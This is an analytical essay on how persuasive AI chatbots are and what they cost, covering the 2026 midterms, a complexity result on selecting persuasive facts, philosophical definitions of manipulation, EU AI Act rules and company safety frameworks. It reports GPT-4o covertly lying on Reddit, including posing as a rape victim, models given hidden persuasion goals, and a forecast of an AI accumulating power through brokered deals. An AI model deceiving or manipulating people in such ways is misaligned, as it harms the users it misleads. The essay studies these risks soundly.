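In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include both of Zaller's steps. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, they compared chatbots with a video of a teacher and with real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, chatbots and videos each increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents, by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later.

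They then worked out what it would cost to reach people outside an experiment:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of persuading that person

To price chatbot conversations, the researchers recruited people through ads on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. For videos, they used the price of YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip.

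| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed chance of persuasion | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would persist in the real world, then used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. They assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the experts' median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530.

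Someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to end, so the same discount may be too large. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. The models were also early ones told to listen and build rapport, and later experiments found that instructions to present facts worked better. The figures therefore don't show which method is cheaper.

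They are more informative about scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even conversations with all of them would produce only about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer on Meta, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than one in 100. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same offer to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That may be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other organisations.

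### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements, and Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

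However, an AI-generated video can't answer a viewer's objections or supply another 30 facts when she hesitates, so its failure to persuade is weak evidence about chatbots.

Campaign texting is a closer test. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to a chatbot's texts, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign with the same rates texted a million voters, the numbers would be:

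- voters who reply: 1,000,000 × 1.7% = 17,000
- voters who stay for an hour or more: 17,000 × 10% to 20% = 1,700 to 3,400

About 998,000 or 997,000 of the million would never have anything like the conversations that researchers study.

Other campaigns had similar response rates. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received just over 10,000 replies, or about 1%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner in an AI texting company puts the response rate at 5% to 10%, but also reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures can be true if the company texted each voter several times.

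If the chatbot persuaded one in 20 of the 17,000 people who replied, as Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would gain 850 votes. At Kalla and Broockman's rate of one in 800, it would gain about 21. Either number could decide a very close local race, but neither would usually change the result in a state with millions of voters. Some people reply only to complain, or because they already support the candidate.

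A more persuasive model would not necessarily get more replies to political texts. NPR reports that in almost all cases a person writes the first text and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Many voters are tired of these texts. One woman in Cleveland received up to five a day, and Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns use technology, argued against using AI to "rescue channels that people already hate".

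Some campaigns had goals other than changing minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he used chatbots to make people feel listened to, although he was "personally pretty against AI". In a day, the chatbots can record what thousands of voters care about, which may help a campaign even if nobody changes sides.

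### What polling errors can show

Tadepalli considers the election results the most compelling evidence. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had been changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who used them most. Polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have done better than predicted.

But polls go wrong for many reasons. Pollsters may misjudge who will vote, some groups may be less willing to answer, and undecided voters may break towards one party. The error combines all of these:

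polling error = late effect of AI + effect of everything else

If AI had gained Republicans half a point after the last polls, while everything else made the polls underestimate Democrats by 4.5 points, Democrats would still have beaten the polls by four points. An effect as small as the 0.13 points in Kalla and Broockman's analysis would be impossible to see.

Timing is another problem, because October polls would already include the effect of an advertisement that persuaded voters in September. The results are still evidence against an enormous late swing towards Republicans, since something else would have had to cancel it. To measure a smaller effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters or districts received AI messages, then compare how the two groups voted.

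Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This shows how little fluent text achieves without an audience, but the sample includes only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might have been harder to find.

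### How persuasive AI is outside the laboratory

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention in the first place, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The low response to campaign texts supports the first claim. Kalla and Broockman's doorstep conversations support the second, since voters listened but did not change their minds.

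These obstacles are larger in some settings than in others. A person looking for an investment fund may turn to a chatbot on their own initiative and have no view about which fund to buy. In such cases AI advice has had large effects in experiments, and the failure of political texts gives little reassurance.

The research organisation Forethought published a broader estimate in October 2026. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional. Linch defines persuasion very widely, to include attracting attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies as well as winning arguments, and the professionals are people who do these things for a living.

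The laboratory results suggest a higher rating, though Linch notes that the donation experiment involved only fractions of a pound. Experiments may also understate what a model can do. In ratings by OpenAI's contractors, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers from Zurich later used GPT-4o secretly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. It ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. It also lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim.

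This comparison is less informative than it looks. OpenAI measured how persuasive the arguments seemed, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match a message's real effect. Users had also come to the forum to have their views challenged, so the researchers faced neither of Simon's obstacles.

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the world, though with moderate uncertainty. That is reasonable for estimating AI's influence today but less reliable for estimating its ability to persuade, because influence could also be low if few people have used AI well or given it access to a large audience. If access is the main limit, influence could grow quickly even if AI gets no better at arguing.

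### Honest persuasion by stronger systems

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI could become superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. An AI that was very good at finding actions that suited both the other person and itself would therefore be very persuasive. Binder treats this as a lower bound on the AI's persuasiveness, since it could also manipulate people.

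Two parties may have few useful deals to make with each other, but a broker who knows many people has more to work with. Among 10 people there are 45 possible pairs, and among 1,000 there are 499,500:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Many more deals are possible when three or more people can take part. For example, a florist might lend her van to a baker, who supplies bread to a retired accountant, who does the florist's books. No two of them could have made this deal alone. Whoever arranges it can ask for something in return.

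Binder's historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had almost no formal authority. Many senators sat on committees that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, found exchanges that senators wanted, and gained influence because everyone knew he had arranged them. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many of the senators who dealt with him disliked or distrusted him.

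An AI could keep track of the wishes of far more people than Johnson could. If it became known for solving problems, people would come to it and tell it more about what they wanted, which would help it find further deals. This would make getting attention much easier, because the AI would not have to send anyone an unwelcome text.

Deals that are good for each person can be bad for everyone together. Suppose a million people each receive an offer worth £100 to them, and every accepted deal gives the AI a little more power, which costs each of the million people 0.1p. Anyone who refuses gives up £100 to save herself 0.1p. If they all accept, each gains £100 but loses 1,000,000 × £0.001 = £1,000.

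This argument doesn't need the first three premises of the exploitability argument. It could hold even if people reasoned perfectly and nobody acted against their own interests in any single deal. Its conclusion is that AI could gain too much power, rather than that it could manipulate people on a large scale. Debiasing would not help, because each person understands the offer correctly.

Binder accepts that competition could limit the danger, since rival AIs would have to offer people better terms, and people might have their own AIs to compare the offers. But a slightly better AI could use its gains to find still better deals, until its rivals could no longer compete.

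The argument is a forecast, and one politician's career is weak evidence for it. Johnson worked among fewer than a hundred senators who dealt with each other constantly and had valuable things to exchange. Ordinary people can already buy and sell in markets, so it is less clear how many deals are left for an AI to find among them. People would also have to trust the AI with private information. Still, the experiments in which facts worked better than psychological techniques fit Binder's view that persuasion doesn't have to be manipulative.

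### How hard persuasive messages are to find

Even an honest persuader has to decide which facts to mention. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies this as a mathematical problem. A persuader has a collection of facts and wants a listener to believe a claim. The question is whether some selection of the facts would raise the listener's belief to a chosen level:

P(claim, given the selected facts) ≥ chosen level

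Imagine a barrister who wants a jury to believe that the gardener stole a painting. The other suspects are the cook, the driver, the tenant and the nephew. She has three facts:

- A clears the cook and the driver.
- B clears the driver and the tenant.
- C clears the tenant and the nephew.

Each fact also casts a little doubt on the gardener's guilt, so she wants to use as few as possible. A and C together clear everyone else, while A and B leave the nephew under suspicion. Adding B to A and C would weaken her case without clearing anyone new. Whether a fact helps her depends on which others she mentions.

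With three facts, she can try every selection. Each additional fact doubles the number of selections, so 20 facts allow about a million and 50 allow more than a quadrillion. Wojtowicz proves that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve many other famously difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Wojtowicz compares persuasion with mathematics, where checking a proof is easier than discovering it.

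The theorem is true, but its published proof contains a mistake. The proof starts from a known hard problem that requires choosing sets so that no two overlap, but the proof's condition is only that no item belongs to all of them. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition, even though every pair overlaps. The proof works if it starts instead from the barrister's problem of choosing the fewest facts that clear every other suspect. Computer scientists call this problem "set cover", and it is also NP-complete.

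The theorem limits AI persuasion less than it might seem to, because it concerns the hardest cases and a persuader rarely needs the best possible selection of facts. If a computer tried every selection, making it 1,000 times faster would let it handle only about ten more facts. But the barrister could start with the fact that clears the most suspects, then keep adding whichever clears the most of those remaining, and she would often end up with a good case. Wojtowicz also notes that some cases are easy. For example, someone who wants to show that an average is high can report only the highest measurements.

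The mathematics also leaves out much of real persuasion. It assumes that the persuader knows how the listener will respond to each fact, and that the listener never asks why she is hearing these facts and not others. It also excludes lies, emotions and biases. The theorem doesn't show whether AI will outperform people, since both face the same problem. It does help explain why persuasion has employed so many lawyers and advertisers, and AI could make the search for persuasive facts much cheaper.

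The theorem is more useful for explaining why sensible people can be persuaded. A juror can follow a barrister's case and see that it supports the conclusion, even if she could not have built it herself. Finding the best case for the other side can be just as hard, so checking what she has heard will not protect her from what the barrister left out. Courts deal with this by giving the other side a barrister too, but a person alone with a chatbot has nobody to argue the other side unless she looks for someone.

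### Long relationships, mass feedback and control of information

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it. In the advertising campaign that offered users no payment, Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation, of which only about 5 cents went to running the model. Without recruitment, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $1 ($0.05 ÷ 0.05), on the same generous assumption that one in 20 changes their mind. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six major chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

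They also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion gives some reason to doubt this, since it found little effect on political views. But it could not reproduce a relationship in which someone has followed a chatbot's advice about her health, job and marriage for several years and found it good. Researchers can't easily test the effect of such a relationship, because they would have to wait for years and then betray the participants' trust.

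Large numbers of conversations would also let a company learn which messages work. Suppose one message persuades 5% of people and another 5.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, a researcher needs about 30,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At roughly $3 per conversation, this would cost about $180,000. A company with a million conversations a day could collect the 60,000 it needs in an hour and a half, then test the next pair of messages.

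In an example from Kalla and Broockman, the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voters it could persuade. In one state, it used the results to choose whom to visit and so gained an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. This is far above the usual effect of close to zero, although the method worked only in some elections.

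A chatbot company would have more data but often the wrong kind. It can see whether users click, buy or come back, but not how they vote or whether they later regret a decision. It could therefore more easily learn to sell products or keep people talking than to change their politics. In the 2025 experiments, a reward model trained on more than 56,000 conversations increased persuasion by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. Nobody has published a comparable test with millions of conversations and continuous feedback.

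The experiments also don't test what happens when an AI controls most of what people see. Tadepalli sets aside the possibility that an AI running a platform could manipulate its recommendations. Yet the reassuring evidence from elections depends on voters hearing from both sides, through newspapers and friends as well as campaigns. If one system chose most of the news someone read and answered their questions about it, they might never see the competing arguments that normally cancel a campaign's influence. The closest experiment is the game with two squares, in which a program controlled which rewards people would see and steered most of their choices without using language.

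## Which kinds of influence count as manipulation

An AI that chose most of someone's news could change their politics without lying. Whether this would be manipulation matters to the exploitability argument, whose conclusion is that AI will be able to manipulate people, not merely persuade them. It also matters to lawmakers who want to ban manipulation without banning argument. The psychologists' dispute about biases affects the answer. A persuader who uses a heuristic seems to be bypassing people's judgment if heuristics are faults, but may be appealing to their judgment if heuristics are often good reasoning.

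### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts into three rough groups. On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such messages worked. Few everyday tactics bypass thought so completely, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers framing effects but misses nagging. Parents who give in to a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening know exactly what she is doing. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing smartly for an interview.

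*Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects what it describes as the most influential account of manipulation, which treats it as trickery. On this account, the manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a preoccupation with something unimportant. Iago does all of this to Othello. But teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without tricking him, since he may be right that they will think less of him if he refuses.

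A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. This account covers the smokers, but not an estate agent who keeps a buyer talking about the new kitchen so that she never looks at the damp wall. The buyer feels no pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover more cases, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common.

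Some recent accounts define manipulation without the word "bypass", as interference with people's ability to respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that anyone who defines it this way has to choose among several notions of reason, including an ecological one. Suppose someone tells a student that Hamburg has a football team in the top league, and she concludes that the city is larger than Heidelberg. She has responded well to a good reason by the ecological standard, but if the standard requires her to weigh all the evidence, she has jumped to a conclusion with her informant's encouragement.

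### A definition based on biases

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote a definition specifically for AI. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind. Their summary describes manipulative AI as "taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information". The full definition is narrower. An AI system's output is manipulative if:

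1. it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do;
2. it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information;
3. it does so in a way that is likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

Rational persuasion also meets the first condition, but it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation.

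Whether an influence counts as manipulation often depends on the third condition. A restaurant that leaves its curtains open so that passers-by can see a full room is using their habit of choosing busy places, but few people would call this manipulation. Three harder cases also depend on this condition.

In the first, a woman asks a chatbot whether her town should build a bypass, and it gives her 37 facts in favour and none against. All are true and relevant, which fits the description of rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, and if she takes the number of facts as a sign of a strong case, she is using a heuristic. Whether her decision-making suffers depends on whether she realises the list is one-sided. A jury knows that a barrister argues one side and that another will reply, but someone who has asked for advice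 is likely to take the list as a fair sample of the evidence and so judge the bypass less well.

In the second case, a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, instead of saying that 10% die. There is some evidence that patients choose surgery more often when they hear the survival rate. Suppose the operation is the best choice for this patient, given what she wants. Framing is on the same list of mechanisms as cherry-picking, so the second condition seems to apply. Whether the third applies, and so whether the surgeon's framing is manipulative, depends on why framing works. If Sher and McKenzie are right that a frame reveals the speaker's opinion, the patient reasons well to take the hint. But the word "survive" may just make surgery feel safer, in a way she would reject if she noticed it. She would then have made the right choice for a bad reason, which the philosopher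 Massimo Renzo counts as manipulation.

Defenders of such framing argue that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The surgeon also has the better option of giving both figures and then openly recommending the operation.

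In the third case, a chatbot tells a traveller that a hotel has only two rooms left when it has fifty. This is manipulation on almost any account, because it creates a false belief, puts her under pressure and misrepresents information. If there really were only two rooms left, the same message would trigger the same heuristic, to hurry when something is scarce, but it would help her. So triggering the heuristic can't be what makes the first message wrong.

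El-Sayed and colleagues argue that exploiting biases and heuristics harms people by damaging their autonomy, even when the outcome is good, and makes bad outcomes more likely by limiting their ability to make a well-informed choice. The second claim holds for the false message but not for the true one, because a persuader who triggers a heuristic where it works well may improve the choice. The paper mentions Gigerenzer's defence of heuristics in a footnote, but only the third condition of the definition allows for it.

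### Misleading cues and indifference to truth

The hotel example suggests that it is wrong to make a cue misleading or to use one that the persuader knows is misleading. An advantage of this test is that people can apply it without settling whether the mind is flawed. Under this test, inventing a shortage is wrong, but mentioning a real one is acceptable. It is also wrong for the chatbot to present the 37 facts as a fair sample, though not if it announces that it is arguing one side.

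But some influence doesn't involve a false cue. Suppose a seller spins a wheel of fortune in front of a buyer, asks whether a painting is worth more or less than the number the wheel lands on, and then invites an offer. The buyer knows the number is random, so the seller has not misled him. If the number still raises his offer, the seller has gained from something much more like a plain defect in the buyer's judgment than a useful heuristic. Nagging is another exception, because parents whose teenager keeps asking for a phone are not misled either.

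Another possibility is that manipulators don't care whether they are giving people good reasons. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. In 2022, Michael Klenk similarly described manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The seller with the wheel and the chatbot that invents a shortage are manipulators by this test, but the surgeon is not if she picked the frame because it conveys her honest opinion of the operation.

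Klenk's account is useful for AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever gets people to buy, vote or stay longest. The algorithm may arrive at tactics that we would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody chose them in order to manipulate. The reward model in the 2025 British experiments resembled this algorithm because it scored replies by how much they were likely to change opinions, not by whether they were accurate.

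However, on this account, even a good message can count as manipulation. If the reward model selects a true and relevant fact because such facts change minds, the listener gets a good reason from a system that would have sent her a bad one just as readily. It therefore seems better to apply the idea to the whole system than to a single reply. One way is to compare how well a system argues for true and false conclusions, since a system indifferent to the truth would do equally well at both. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to be truthful made it much worse at promoting mostly false theories but left it about as good at arguing against them.

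### Good arguments in too few hands

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, asks whether anything would be wrong with an AI that persuaded people only with genuine arguments for conclusions its owners sincerely believed. McKenna thinks people who changed their minds in response would be perfectly rational. Someone who becomes more favourable to a tax cut after hearing good arguments for it has learned something. AI systems make mistakes, but so do the people she might have asked instead.

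McKenna still sees a resemblance between chatbots and the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who had a reputation for arguing any side for a fee. A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on what the user requests. McKenna compares this to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, does not care what is true. If a chatbot has no attitudes at all, it is indifferent to the truth in a more literal sense.

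McKenna thinks the main danger is to what he calls the marketplace of arguments. People can't think of every argument themselves, so they rely on newspapers, universities and one another to supply a reasonable selection. Suppose the residents of a town hear ten good arguments for a bypass and ten against. A construction company then uses AI to produce and spread 80 more good arguments in favour. The share of arguments supporting the bypass rises from 50% to 90% without any false statements. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI systems, so they could end up deciding which arguments most people hear.

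One reply is that the same chatbots will argue the other side for anyone who asks, which newspapers rarely do. A resident can get 80 arguments against the bypass in a few minutes. This reduces the danger only for people who think to ask. McKenna also assumed that AI was roughly as persuasive as people and doubted that it would become much more so. The 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers has made that assumption outdated, but the concern about who supplies the arguments applies whether or not AI is more persuasive than people.

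McKenna worries about power more than manipulation, and rules against manipulation might do little to address that worry. He also doubts that ethical rules for persuasive AI would settle political disputes. If a health department uses chatbots to encourage vaccination, people who think the vaccine is dangerous won't agree that the chatbots are telling the truth. This disagreement is a problem for any definition of manipulation that depends on whether a cue is misleading, because somebody has to decide what is true.

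### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two separate bans that are easy to confuse. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

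1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

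Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives some of the Commission's examples, such as a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and advertisements for predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes. This ban doesn't cover weaknesses that everybody shares, so a chatbot that exploits anchoring in adults generally could break only the first ban.

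The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, reproduced in *Regulating AI* by Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, would have added people's "known or predicted personality traits" to the second ban. The final Act leaves these traits out, so targeting anxious or impulsive people is not enough to bring a system under Article 5(1)(b).

The dispute about biases also affects how to read the first ban. The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the guidelines describe them as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Zhong and colleagues, working from the 2023 draft, similarly used Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics to explain what the term should cover. Both approaches leave open whether influencing someone through a heuristic that works well is manipulative. The ban's conditions on informed decisions and harm would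 exclude most such cases, and the guidelines allow emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate.

Subliminal techniques are listed first in the Article 5 ban but have the weakest evidence behind them. Zhong and colleagues recount James Vicary's 1957 cinema experiment, in which flashing "Eat popcorn" on the screen for 1/3000th of a second at a time supposedly raised popcorn sales by 57.7%. Researchers have often questioned whether the result was genuine, and some wanted to drop subliminal techniques from Article 5.

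### How much harm the ban requires

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines' criteria include how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the victims are, but the effect on individuals must always be significant. This leaves a gap where AI's reach matters most, in small harms spread across many people. If a chatbot lied about shortages and ten million travellers each lost €5 as a result, the total loss would be €50 million, but no traveller would have lost much. Other EU laws might still apply, such as consumer law, which requires only that an unfair practice be likely to distort an average customer's decision.

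A company can break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) without intending harm, because the ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective. A provider can avoid the ban if it took suitable precautions and the effect was incidental. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before release. A chatbot that makes things up by mistake does not break the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

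The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly, but its guidelines are not binding.

Giving someone many true but one-sided facts about a bypass would probably count as lawful persuasion, particularly if the chatbot was open about its aim. The ban in Article 5 would be much more likely to cover a dishonest AI adviser that talked someone into investing their savings in a bad fund. Article 5 therefore seems to fit the experiments with hidden goals better than the political conversations in which AI has been most carefully tested.

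The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 without changing either ban on manipulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives sexual images as the reason for the changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows two new bans, one on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that when the amendment was signed in July, the new bans were set to take effect from 2 December 2026.

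### How AI companies treat persuasion

The Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests its models for. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

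Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the equivalent policy. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

This threshold depends on how much a model can change and how much harm follows, not on whether it exploits a bias. That makes sense because, in DeepMind's later experiments, telling a model to use manipulative tactics often added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal. A test that only searched a model's replies for flattery, guilt and false urgency could miss most of the model's influence. But a test that measured only changes of opinion could not tell a manipulator from a good teacher, so evaluators also need to check whether people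 end up with more accurate beliefs and better decisions.
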